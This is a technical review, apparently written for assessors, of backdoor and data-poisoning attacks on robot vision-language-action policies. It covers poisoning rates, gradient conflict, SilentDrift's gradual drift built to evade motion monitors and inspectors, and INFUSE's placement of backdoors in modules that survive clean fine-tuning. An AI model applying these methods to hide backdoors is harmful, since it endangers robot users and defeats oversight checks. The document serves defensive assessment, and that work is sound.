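*BadVLA* compares its method with two simpler attacks, both of which produced policies that never completed a task, even without the trigger. But one poisoned episode was enough for DropVLA to work, and three were enough for "!Imperio".

One of the simpler attacks paired the trigger with random actions. If each triggered example has its own random action, there is no rule for the network to learn. A model that chooses among 256 bins can do no better than give each bin the same probability, which leaves an average loss of

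$$\ln 256 \approx 5.5$$

for every number in the action. The triggered examples therefore keep producing large, contradictory updates after the clean examples have settled. A model trained on absolute error has a similar problem, because its best answer lies in the middle of the random values and each example still pulls it up or down. With a consistent target, such as an open gripper, the network can learn the rule and the updates shrink.

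Random targets can't be the whole explanation. In *State Backdoor*, random actions damaged clean performance but still implanted a fairly effective backdoor.

The other simple attack in *BadVLA* failed just as badly. It used a fixed rule that pushed each number in the action towards the end of its range farther from the correct value. This rule is hard to learn when the correct value is near the middle, because a tiny change there moves the target from one extreme to the other. The attack also gave triggered and clean examples equal weight in the loss.

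*BadVLA* doesn't report the poisoning rate for the random-action attack. If it was similarly high, a large part of the training signal was noise. These two failures are therefore good evidence that heavy, incoherent poisoning ruins a policy, but not that ordinary data poisoning can't work on VLAs.

### Testing ATAAT's explanation

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call gradient interference. A clean image and its triggered copy look almost identical but require different actions, so their gradients conflict. They measured the conflict by the cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. In an adapted version of BadVLA, the cosine stayed around −0.4. They attribute clean success rates of 4.5% to 17.5% on LIBERO-Spatial to this conflict.

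A short calculation shows what a conflict of this size should do. Let $p$ be the share of poisoned examples, $g_c$ and $g_b$ the clean and backdoor gradients, and $\theta$ the angle between them. Training follows the weighted average of the two gradients, so the progress of a small step on the clean task is proportional to

$$g_c\cdot\big[(1-p)\,g_c + p\,g_b\big] = (1-p)\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + p\cos\theta\,\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert$$

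With a 5% poisoning rate, a cosine of −0.4 and gradients of length 1, this is $0.95-0.02=0.93$. Clean training alone would give 1, so the policy keeps 93% of its progress on the clean task. The same calculation for the backdoor gives $0.05-0.38=-0.33$, so the step weakens the backdoor. The backdoor gradient would have to be about 48 times as long as the clean one to stop progress on the clean task. Gradient conflict can therefore explain why a backdoor fails to form, but it is a poor explanation for why a policy can't do its normal task.

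One of Chen and colleagues' own tests supports this reading. Their method for data-only attackers adds a faint pattern to the poisoned images to reduce the conflict. When they left the pattern out, the targeted ASR on LIBERO-10 fell from 84.7% to 3.2%, but clean success stayed at 88.1%. This version used a visible trigger and ordinary training, much like the baseline that supposedly collapsed to 4.5% on LIBERO-Spatial.

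*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also measured conflicting gradients in ordinary training on OpenVLA-OFT, with an average cosine of −0.103. At a 1% poisoning rate, the model still kept clean success rates on LIBERO-Spatial of 86.2% under GoBA and 91.6% under BackdoorVLA. In published tests of both attacks at higher poisoning rates on the original OpenVLA, which Chen and colleagues used, clean success on this suite also stayed above 85%.

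The collapsed baselines probably had some other training problem. The worst finished with a loss of 1.68, compared with 0.12 for clean training. If the clean examples had kept their normal loss, the poisoned 5% of examples would have needed an average loss of about 31, far above the 5.5 that results from guessing evenly among 256 bins, so the network had almost certainly failed to learn the clean examples too.

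ATAAT's reported successes are more plausible. With the faint pattern and a 5% poisoning rate, the targeted attack success rate was 83.5% on LIBERO-Spatial and 85.9% on LIBERO-Object, with clean success rates of about 89% and 90%. The claim of more than 80% applies only to this data-poisoning version, since the attack on dormant neurons stayed below 75% on both suites.

To make the pattern, the attacker changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, using a public image encoder to find changes that put the poisoned and clean gradients at right angles. This worked with two encoders trained to match images with text (83.5% and 81.4%), but much less well with two ordinary image classifiers (22.7% and 14.2%). The attacker therefore needs a public encoder whose features resemble those of the victim's model.

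The pattern may not be necessary. BackdoorVLA scored higher on both suites using only an object and a trigger word, with OpenVLA at a 4% poisoning rate. Its definition of success may differ from ATAAT's, and *ATAAT* doesn't compare the two. Chen and colleagues also say the visible trigger is enough once training is over, but they give no success rates for their physical tests, where a printed or real object would have to work without the pattern.

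### Converting poisoning rates into episodes

The table converts the published poisoning rates into numbers of episodes. Each result uses its study's own definition of success.

| Attack and test | Poisoning rate | Poisoned episodes | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA), LIBERO-Spatial | 0.31% | About 1 of 432 | Data only | Forced release, 98.7% |
| Bühler and Schutera ("!Imperio"), one real task | 0.9% | 3 of 323 | Data only | Failure, 100% |
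| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, LIBERO-Spatial | 1% | 5 of 500 | Training | Substituted task, 86.4% |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, four real tasks | About 1% | 2 per task, with 200 clean | Training | Substituted task, 57.5% |
| Li and colleagues (BackdoorVLA), OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 4% | About 20 of 500 | Data only | Substituted task, 90.0% |
| Chen and colleagues (ATAAT), LIBERO-Spatial | 5% | 1 to 3 per task | Data only | Chosen action, 83.5% |
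| Zhou and colleagues (GoBA), π0, LIBERO-Spatial | 9.1% | 5 per task, with 50 clean | Data only | Substituted task, 95.1% |
| *State Backdoor*, five real tasks | 10% | About 10 per task | Data only | Failure, 91% to 96% |
| Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, industrial arms | 10% | 5 of 50 | Data only | Chosen error, 8 to 10 of 10 runs |

Five poisoned episodes are 1% of the data in LIBERO-Spatial but 10% in the industrial tests. At OpenVLA's scale, 1% would be 9,700 episodes. Kalra and colleagues' 2.31% isn't in the table because it is a share of images rather than episodes, and an attacker could spread those images over nearly every episode or concentrate them in a few.

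The number of times the network trains on poisoned examples depends on how the laboratory sets the length of training. Suppose that $m$ of $N$ episodes are poisoned, that each episode supplies $L$ examples, and that training runs for $S$ steps with $B$ examples per step. The network passes over the dataset $SB/(NL)$ times, so the number of poisoned examples it processes is

$$mL \times \frac{SB}{NL} = SB\,\frac{m}{N}$$

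If the laboratory fixes the number of training steps, the poison's effect depends on the share of poisoned episodes, $m/N$, so adding clean episodes dilutes it. If the laboratory fixes the number of passes over the data, the network trains on each poisoned episode equally often, regardless of dataset size. Extra clean data still helps because it adds examples that compete with the backdoor, so neither the count nor the percentage of poisoned episodes is enough alone.

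An attack that fails at one poisoning rate may work at a slightly higher one. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested vision-language models, which produce text instead of movements. Image triggers that worked poorly at a 1% poisoning rate became consistently effective at about 5%, while normal performance varied considerably between triggers.

There is no safe number of poisoned episodes. The number needed to plant a backdoor depends on the behaviour, the variety of the clean data and the length of training. For a small fine-tuning set, an assessor should assume that someone who contributes even one episode could plant a simple backdoor.

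### Why not just use a printed patch?

An attacker who has the model's exact weights and only wants the robot to fail often has no need to tamper with its training. If they can put a trigger object, such as a mug, on the robot's table, they could put a printed adversarial pattern there instead.

A patch also requires access, though of a different kind. In *TRAP*, Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the victim's weights or can compute the pattern on a similar model. The attacker may also need to measure the camera's angle to the table and how it records printed colours. The pattern must keep working at every prediction as the robot moves. An outsider won't have the final weights of a model that a user fine-tunes privately, but an attacker who poisons the data doesn't need them.

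Li and colleagues argue in *AttackVLA* that backdoors also control a robot more precisely than patches do, because training can teach the model new actions. A patch can only redirect abilities the model already has, although those are enough to make a robot hand over a knife, as in *TRAP*.

The objection is strongest against attacks that require control of training and later a person in the room. It is much weaker against a poisoned public dataset or base model, because one act of tampering can affect many users and the trigger may be an object they already own.

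### A provenance checklist

The assessor should reconstruct the history of the data and weights before choosing which triggers to test. For the data, the record should cover:

- **Origin:** who recorded each episode, on which robot and when, and who could edit it afterwards.
- **Version:** a cryptographic hash of the exact files used in training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so it can reveal later edits but not poison that was there from the start.
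- **Exposure:** how many episodes each contributor supplied for each task, and how many times training passed over them.
- **Agreement:** whether the actions match the images and the outcome matches the instruction. Replaying actions in simulation can expose edited labels, and watching the videos can expose demonstrations of the wrong task.
- **Coincidences:** any object, mark, word or starting pose that appears mainly with one action or in one contributor's episodes. This is the most useful check for clean-label poisoning, where every action is correct.

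For the weights, it should cover:

- **Ancestry:** the base model and every adapter, fine-tuning run and conversion that followed, with the person or firm responsible for each. Merged adapters belong on this list even though they no longer exist as separate files.
- **Handovers:** a hash from the publisher, obtained separately from the download, and another for the file on the robot. A mismatch could reveal tampering after release, such as the changed bits in *FlipVLA*.
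- **Training:** the code, loss function, settings and logs. If a hired firm did the training, the client should keep the original demonstrations and use them to train an independent control policy from a trusted base model.
- **Host checks:** what the site that distributed the files actually examined. A scan for malicious code can't establish how a policy behaves when a trigger is present.

The assessor should also note who can enter the robot's workspace, edit its camera images, write its instructions or set its starting pose. If the record of a step is missing, the first triggers to test are those that the person responsible for that step could have planted and that someone could present at the robot's site.

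## Checking whether ordinary tests would notice

Suppose the provenance record has gaps, but the policy has already passed several hundred ordinary test runs. Whether those runs would have exposed a backdoor depends on what the attacker managed to hide. Attack papers use the word "stealthy" for four different claims:

- the policy still does its normal work when the trigger is absent
- the trigger looks like something that belongs in the scene
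- the robot's movements look normal while the backdoor is active
- the poisoned episodes look normal to someone inspecting the dataset

Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. A backdoored policy may have perfect clean success but need a bright red dot to activate it, or it may have an inconspicuous trigger that makes the arm swing wildly. Attack papers routinely measure clean success, but there is much less evidence for the other three claims.

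### How small a drop a clean test can detect

If a policy's true success rate is $p$ and a tester runs $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a policy succeeds in 95% of 200 test episodes, the standard error of its success rate is 1.5 percentage points. When it is compared with an untampered policy tested over the same number of episodes, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, so the tester can't tell a two-point drop from chance. Detecting a drop from 95% to 93% with 80% probability would take about 2,200 episodes with each policy.

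Physical tests are usually far smaller. Zhang and colleagues judged clean performance on industrial arms from ten runs per task. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 49% to 94% for the true success rate after 8 successes in 10 runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% after 20 successes in 20 runs. It also warns that runs sharing a setup or an operator may be correlated, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

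The LIBERO results in *State Backdoor* show how noisy these comparisons can be. Across five models and four suites, the tampered policy did better than the untampered one in 10 of 20 cases and worse in the other 10. The changes ranged from −6.6 to +6.8 points and averaged −0.1. Together, the 20 comparisons make an average loss of more than about two points unlikely, but any one of them alone would be very weak evidence.

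A statistically non-significant drop can mean that a change is harmless or that the experiment was too small to tell, as Cui and colleagues point out in their work on robot hardware changes, yet papers often treat it as no drop. It is better to choose a tolerable drop beforehand, say five percentage points, and check whether the confidence interval for the difference in success rates excludes it. With 200 episodes per policy and identical measured success rates of 95%, the interval extends 4.3 points either way, so it narrowly excludes a five-point drop.

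Running both policies from the same starting scenes can help, because the comparison then depends on the scenes where one succeeds and the other fails. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared a new policy with π0.5 in 10,030 such pairs. The new policy alone succeeded in 661 and π0.5 alone in 484, a difference of 1.8 points with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4. But three training runs of the new method that differed only in random seed also scored up to about one point apart on the same suite. A real drop of one point may therefore come from ordinary variation between training runs rather than tampering.

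Some attacks lower a policy's clean success rate enough for a clean test to detect. When *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* re-ran BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA-OFT at a 1% poisoning rate, clean success on LIBERO-Object was 67.2%, compared with a published 98.4% for an untampered policy. About 20 runs of each policy would usually reveal a gap that large, although the re-run's shorter clean training may explain part of the gap.

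Syeda and Elmahallawy report "perfect clean-task performance" for their attacks, but the 100% behind that claim is the share of clean camera frames for which the predicted action did not match the attacker's. They report that the backdoored policies completed 83% to 91% of clean episodes.

### Why more clean runs don't reveal the trigger

Let $f$ be the share of test runs in which the trigger happens to appear, $p$ the success rate without it and $q$ the rate with it. The test measures, on average,

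$$(1-f)\,p + f\,q$$

If the trigger never appears, $f=0$ and $q$ drops out. Ten thousand runs would then measure $p$ very precisely but provide no information about $q$.

Ordinary tests tend to keep $f$ at zero because they repeat the same scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect mappings memorised from the training set, so a high score covers a narrower range of situations than it seems to. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the related point that support for a claim that a policy can handle unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects were tested, not how many runs. The same applies to triggers, because more runs with the same ten objects don't test any new ones.

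More varied tests are more likely to include a trigger, but they also cause more ordinary failures. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.7% of runs with changed lighting, 56.4% with a changed camera and 31.9% with a changed starting pose. Someone who saw only the last result might suspect a backdoor triggered by joint position. These tests therefore need the untampered control as much as a search for a known trigger does.

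### Whether the trigger looks ordinary

Syeda and Elmahallawy are unusual in measuring how visible a trigger is. One of their attacks adds a checkerboard pattern to the camera image, which they first describe as imperceptible. They then report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 19.87 decibels. PSNR compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical error:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}$$

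The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is about 26 brightness levels out of 255, or a tenth of the full range. The images also scored only 0.457 on a measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. According to the paper, the pattern is visible, and its strength was chosen to evade automatic detectors rather than people.

Other claims rest on judgement. An and colleagues call their inverted cups and background objects "exceptionally difficult to detect manually" because such things belong in a kitchen or office. *State Backdoor* compares photographs of a slightly shifted arm with photographs of coloured trigger objects. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper reports how many observers noticed the trigger.

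Researchers could easily get such a count by showing operators a mixture of normal and triggered scenes and asking which ones looked wrong. They could then report both the triggers the operators spotted and the false alarms. The operators should see whatever they would see at work, because a dot overlaid on the camera image is invisible to a person in the room but may be obvious to someone watching the recording.

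### SilentDrift: small offsets between camera images

Hiding the movement is harder than hiding the trigger. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, a different team from the one that wrote *DropVLA*, describe an attack meant to look like a near miss. SilentDrift needs two common design choices, action chunks and relative movements. If the policy adds an error $\delta_i$ to each movement in a chunk of $K$ actions, the hand ends up displaced by

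$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\delta_i$$

because no new image reaches the policy until the chunk ends. With absolute target positions, each command would specify the destination afresh and the errors wouldn't add up.

For example, an extra 2 mm in each of eight steps would leave the hand 16 mm off. A gripper that opens 80 mm has 10 mm to spare on each side of an object 60 mm wide, so one finger would land on the object.

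A constant extra 2 mm has a flaw from the attacker's point of view. The hand's speed jumps at the first altered step, and a monitor that checks acceleration might notice. SilentDrift instead introduces the error gradually, using a curve from computer graphics called smootherstep:

$$S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The curve rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. The table shows this curve applied to the same eight-step illustration, with distances in millimetres.

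| Step | Constant: added | Constant: total | Smooth: added | Smooth: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

People and robots also speed up gradually when they reach for something, so the start of the drift resembles an ordinary course correction. But a gradual start reduces the total displacement for the same maximum step size.

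The end of the drift is less natural than Xu and colleagues suggest. They add $S$ to the relative movements, so it describes extra speed, which is greatest in the last step. The extra movement must then either stop abruptly or carry on at full speed. They prove that $S$ has zero slope at both ends and conclude that the drift starts and stops gently, which would be true if $S$ described the hand's position.

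Smoothing the commands wouldn't necessarily remove the drift. Some policies average overlapping predictions, which reduces random errors because they partly cancel out. A slowly changing offset is nearly the same in every prediction, so it remains after averaging. Xu and colleagues' proof of this assumes that the drift lasts much longer than a chunk, which is doubtful when the final approach is short and a chunk is 50 steps.

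### What SilentDrift measured

The tests used π0 and VLA-Adapter, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, on the four standard LIBERO suites. The attacker could alter only the training data and poisoned one episode per task, about 2% of the data. In those episodes, a small red dot appeared and the actions drifted once the robot's hand came within 15 cm of the object. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the poisoned policy's success rate without the trigger that is lost when the trigger is present. All results are percentages.

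| Model and suite | Untampered, no trigger | Tampered, no trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, Spatial | 99.8 | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| VLA-Adapter, Object | 98.4 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| VLA-Adapter, Goal | 96.2 | 95.2 | 88.7 |
| VLA-Adapter, Long | 91.8 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| π0, Spatial | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| π0, Object | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| π0, Goal | 94.6 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| π0, Long | 84.2 | 83.6 | 90.1 |

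The clean rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 episodes per suite, as in *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026). If each suite did have 500 episodes, the three-point drop for VLA-Adapter on the long tasks could be due to chance. Its average drop of 1.3 points over all four suites is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. An owner with only 200 test runs would have been unlikely to detect that average drop.

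The evidence about motion is much weaker. Xu and colleagues show video frames and a pair of hand paths from one bowl task, but report no measured speeds, accelerations or forces from the robot's runs. Smooth training examples don't guarantee smooth movements from the trained policy. The ASR counts any failure, so it can't show how many runs ended in a near miss.

The size of the drift is also unclear. The paper gives it as 0.3 metres, but the drift begins only 0.15 metres from the object. An error that large would be hard to mistake for a near miss, so the number may be a scale factor rather than a distance.

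The attack doesn't seem to need smoothness, since a constant offset had a similar attack success rate. Timing matters more. When the dot appeared only 5 cm from the object, the success rate was low because too little of the approach remained for the error to build up. An attacker therefore has to track the hand at run time and insert the dot into the camera's images at the right moment, which requires far more access than contributing a few demonstrations.

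Syeda and Elmahallawy could not reproduce SilentDrift. Its ASR was zero on SmolVLA with a 2% poisoning rate and recordings from two tasks. However, they scored only the first action in each predicted chunk, which is a poor test for an error that starts near zero and grows. Recordings from this kind of arm also usually store joint targets rather than relative hand movements, so the errors may not have accumulated.

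Their re-run does give a rough measure of how unusual triggered actions look. An outlier detector flagged 96% to 99% of the triggered predictions from State Backdoor and *BadVLA*, so those attacks clearly don't produce ordinary-looking actions. It flagged only 0% to 8% for SilentDrift, but that result isn't very informative because the attack apparently hadn't worked.

### Replanning at every step

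If the drift builds up because the policy doesn't process new images, an obvious countermeasure is to predict again after every action. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this cut the attack success rate to 56.1%. Lengthening the chunk from one action to four accounted for most of the increase in vulnerability.

Replanning weakens the attack but does not remove the backdoor, and an ASR of 56.1% is still very high. A new image lets a policy correct an accidental error, but a backdoored policy that sees the trigger again may add the next part of the drift. Xu and colleagues argue that errors stay bounded with single actions, but this assumes that the policy tries to correct them.

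The paper says that predicting at every step would make the robot too slow for real-time control, but it gives no timings. A policy that normally runs eight actions per prediction would need eight times as many predictions. At 20 actions a second, each prediction would have to finish within 50 ms. A network that takes 200 ms could send only five actions a second, which may itself lower the robot's success rate.

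Xu and colleagues suggest shortening the action chunks only near an object, where a small error does the most harm. In a 200-step episode, eight-action chunks need 25 predictions. Replanning at every step for the 30 steps closest to the object would raise this to about 52, compared with 200 for replanning at every step of the episode. They haven't tested the idea, and they warn that a monitor that shortens chunks too often would make normal movements jerky.

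An assessor can also make a suspect policy replan at every step. If it then fails less often with the trigger, accumulated drift may be part of the cause. The untampered control needs the same change, because a different chunk length can alter an ordinary policy's performance too.

### Would an inspector notice the poisoned episodes?

Xu and colleagues state that SilentDrift's drift is "visually indistinguishable to human evaluators". They don't report how many evaluators there were, what they saw or how often they were wrong. In a comparison table, they list SilentDrift as passing "human replay" and "kinematic sensor" checks that *BadVLA*, GoBA and *DropVLA*'s attack fail, but they give no measurements for these results either.

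"Replay" can mean watching the recorded video or running the recorded actions in a simulator. SilentDrift alters the actions but only adds a dot to the camera images, so the video still shows the original, successful grasp. Only the simulator run should show the hand miss the object.

The paper also compares training-loss curves with and without the poisoned data and finds them indistinguishable. This is weak evidence because poisoned episodes make up only 2% of the data. Even if their loss were twice as high as normal, the average would rise by 2%, which would be hard to see on a plot.

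Running the actions in a simulator wouldn't expose the clean-label poisoning that Kalra and colleagues tested, because those actions are correct. Zhang and colleagues kept their altered movements physically executable, but an executable movement can still look strange to a person who knows the task.

An inspector who checks only a sample of episodes may also miss the poisoned ones. If 10 of 500 episodes are poisoned and the inspector checks 50 at random, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one poisoned episode. If the inspector recognises only half of the poisoned episodes in the sample, the chance of finding any falls to 40%. In *DropVLA*'s smallest test, one of 432 episodes was poisoned, and a random sample of 50 would include it only 12% of the time. Checking every episode automatically and then watching the unusual ones would be a better use of time.

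### What to record besides success

A success rate reduces each run to one bit. The logs that a test for a forced release needs, with the hand's path, every predicted action chunk and the gripper commands, are worth keeping for ordinary runs too. The assessor should add two measurements:

- the contact forces, including the largest force and when it occurred
- the hand's position relative to the object when the fingers start to close, and relative to the destination when they open

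The log should record the whole path, because checking only where the hand stops would miss small errors. An and colleagues tried rejecting movements that ended more than 10 cm from the target. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 17.8% for their attack that locks the arm in a fixed pose, but only to 82.2% for the one that adds a small constant offset.

Measuring contact forces can reveal harm that the success rate misses, such as a finger pressing on the rim of a bowl before a successful grasp. Many research arms can estimate force at the hand. On a cheap arm without force sensing, motor current is a rough substitute.

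The position at the grasp is probably the most useful measurement for an attack like SilentDrift. Ordinary errors should scatter around the usual grasp point, while a planted offset may push the hand the same way each time. Suppose that ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 5 mm along one axis. After 20 runs with the trigger and 20 without, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

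$$5\ \text{mm}\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 1.6\ \text{mm}$$

A consistent 5 mm shift would stand out clearly, even if the gripper were wide enough for every run to succeed. To reduce the number of runs, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) likewise recommends combining measures that are more informative than success or failure with tests that stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

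## Checking whether further training removes the backdoor

Fine-tuning a backdoored base model on clean demonstrations changes some of the weights behind the backdoor, but published results conflict on whether this removes it. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives clean fine-tuning almost intact, while Zhou and colleagues (not the team that developed GoBA) report that the same backdoor mostly disappears.

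### Why clean training may or may not erase it

Normal and triggered behaviour depend on the same weights, so training that improves the user's task can also disturb the response to the trigger. Networks often lose abilities that they don't use during further training. The watermark in *State Backdoor*, a planted response to a secret starting pose, gradually faded in this way.

However, clean demonstrations never pair the trigger with a correct action, so they don't directly correct the policy's response to it. The effect is easiest to see in a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Each training example changes $W$ by an amount proportional to $\delta x^{\top}$, where $\delta$ measures the error at the layer's output. After many steps with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is a sum of such terms. If the trigger adds a component $u$ to the layer's input, the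 response to that component changes by

$$\Delta W\,u = -\eta \sum_s \delta_s\,(x_s\cdot u)$$

If $u$ is at right angles to every clean input $x_s$, each product $x_s\cdot u$ is zero, and the layer's response to the trigger stays as the attacker left it however long the user trains. In real networks, though, trigger features usually overlap somewhat with clean ones, earlier layers also change, and many optimisers shrink all weights slightly at each step. A backdoor may therefore fade, even though clean training does not specifically target it.

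A trigger can also turn up in the user's demonstrations by chance. If the trigger is an open drawer and the user records correct demonstrations with a drawer open, fine-tuning trains the policy to ignore it. An attacker who publishes a base model therefore faces a trade-off, because a trigger common enough to appear in many homes may also appear in many users' training data.

### BadVLA's own fine-tuning test

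*BadVLA* planted its backdoor in four OpenVLA policies, one for each LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned each policy on clean data from the other suites. The table gives the clean success rate followed by the ASR, both in per cent, on the suite used for the second fine-tuning.

| Backdoor planted on | LIBERO-10 | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object | LIBERO-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | – | 70.0 / 71.2 | 98.3 / 100 | 86.7 / 91.3 |
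| LIBERO-Goal | 81.7 / 86.0 | – | 96.7 / 98.4 | 100 / 100 |
| LIBERO-Object | 93.3 / 98.2 | 93.3 / 94.9 | – | 95.0 / 100 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 78.3 / 82.4 | 95.0 / 96.6 | 100 / 100 | – |

The average ASR over these twelve tests is 93.3%. The paper's own averages also include each policy's original suite, where nothing had changed.

All twelve scores match the value *BadVLA*'s formula gives when no triggered run succeeds. The 71.2% score, for example, is the clean success rate of 70.0% divided by the baseline of 98.3%. The lower scores therefore come from policies that hadn't fully learned their new tasks, and there is no sign that the backdoor weakened in any of them.

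*BadVLA* doesn't report how many steps the second fine-tuning took, which parts of the model it updated or which trigger it used. The trigger was probably the pixel block, because the clean success rates on the original suites match those from the main pixel-block test. The 3,000 and 30,000 training steps the paper gives for OpenVLA are the lengths of the attack's own two stages.

### Transfer without any training

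The same experiment tested each backdoored policy on the other suites before the second fine-tuning. Clean success and ASR were both zero on all of them. A policy that can't do a task always has an ASR of zero under *BadVLA*'s formula, whatever the trigger does, so these results don't show that the backdoor was inactive.

The abstract of the *BadVLA* conference paper claims robustness to both "task transfers" and "model fine-tuning", but both claims rest on this one experiment, in which the policies could do the new tasks only after more training. The experiment is evidence that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, but the tests without training are uninformative because the policies couldn't do the tasks. DropVLA's forced release did carry over to LIBERO-Goal, where its score didn't depend on completing the task.

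### How INFUSE finds the parts that barely change

Zhou and colleagues designed their attack, INFUSE, for the publisher of a base model. The attacker first fine-tunes a clean copy on several datasets, as users would, and measures how much each module changes. For a module $i$ with $N_i$ weights, let $\theta^{(0)}$ be the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta^{(f)}$ the weights after it. Three measures then describe the change:

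$$D_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p}\left|\theta^{(f)}_p-\theta^{(0)}_p\right|, \qquad F_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{p}\left|\theta^{(f)}_p-\theta^{(0)}_p\right|\sqrt{G_p}, \qquad A_i = 1-\text{CKA}\!\left(H^{(0)}_i,H^{(f)}_i\right)$$

$D_i$ is the average change per weight. $F_i$ gives more importance to weights that strongly affect the loss, using the average squared gradient $G_p$. $A_i$ compares the module's outputs $H_i$ on the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). These measures can disagree because the size of a weight's change doesn't determine how much the output changes. INFUSE puts each measure on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 and averages the three equally.

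The attacker then selects modules, starting with the most stable, until they account for a set share of the total importance-weighted change. This limit matters because the average change per weight doesn't account for a module's size. A module with a thousand times as many weights as another can change just as much in total, even if each weight moves a thousandth as far.

In OpenVLA-OFT, the stable parts were the vision backbone, the projector that passes image features to the language model, and the language model itself. Their weights changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those in the action head, which outputs the movements, and the small module that reads the joint angles. INFUSE hides the backdoor in the stable parts, which make up most of the network.

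### Planting the backdoor in those parts

Zhou and colleagues made the poisoned data by adding an object, such as a blue mug, to simulated scenes that were otherwise the same as clean ones, then recording new demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. The attacker trains on clean and poisoned demonstrations together, updating only the stable modules.

Freezing the action head had a large effect. The table gives ASRs after the user's clean fine-tuning, averaged over four LIBERO suites.

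| Parts the attacker trained | ASR after clean fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the parts that change a lot | 10.8 |
| The whole model | 42.2 |
| Only the stable parts | 95.3 |

Training the whole model works much worse even though it includes the stable parts, probably because part of the backdoor ends up in the action head, where the user's fine-tuning overwrites it. Changing the action head is likely an easy way to reduce the error on poisoned examples. If the attacker freezes the action head, training has to build the entire response in parts that later change little.

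Even the 10.8% overstates what remained of that backdoor. On LIBERO-Object, the policy succeeded in 76.0% of runs without the trigger and 77.5% with it, yet its ASR was 15.3%. The untampered model succeeded in over 96% of runs, and the ASR formula includes the policy's lower overall success rate as if the trigger had caused it.

Chen and colleagues make a similar argument for ATAAT's dormant-neuron attack. They argue that a backdoor in dormant neurons should last because clean training mostly updates active ones. But a neuron that is dormant on the attacker's clean data may become active on a user's new tasks.

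### What remained after users' fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoors while training on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, then fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0.5 on clean data from the four usual suites. They fine-tuned SpatialVLA on Bridge, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations, and tested it in SimplerEnv. The real-arm tests used OpenVLA-OFT on a Franka arm. Each pair of numbers in the table shows the percentage success rates without and then with the trigger, after clean fine-tuning.

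| Model and task | Untampered | BadVLA | INFUSE | ASR, BadVLA | ASR, INFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 96.9 / 96.2 | 92.4 / 54.0 | 95.6 / 2.0 | 41.8 | 96.6 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 98.1 / 96.6 | 95.5 / 60.6 | 98.0 / 0.0 | 36.3 | 99.9 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 95.5 / 95.5 | 75.5 / 67.8 | 94.0 / 5.0 | 22.9 | 93.3 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 85.0 / 66.4 | 92.2 / 5.4 | 25.9 | 91.3 |
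| π0.5, LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 98.0 | 91.6 / 56.2 | 92.0 / 20.6 | 39.5 | 73.5 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 97.6 | 90.6 / 66.8 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 29.1 | 94.1 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 97.8 | 89.8 / 20.4 | 89.4 / 9.0 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 92.0 / 91.6 | 82.0 / 50.8 | 88.8 / 3.2 | 39.7 | 93.1 |
| SpatialVLA, spoon on towel | 16.7 / 16.5 | 15.2 / 11.2 | 14.6 / 1.0 | 29.2 | 82.1 |
| SpatialVLA, carrot on plate | 25.0 / 24.8 | 24.4 / 16.4 | 24.0 / 0.0 | 33.1 | 96.0 |
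| SpatialVLA, stack blocks | 29.2 / 29.2 | 25.4 / 16.0 | 28.6 / 1.6 | 39.3 | 92.6 |
| SpatialVLA, eggplant in basket | 100 / 100 | 100 / 44.0 | 96.0 / 0.0 | 56.0 | 96.0 |
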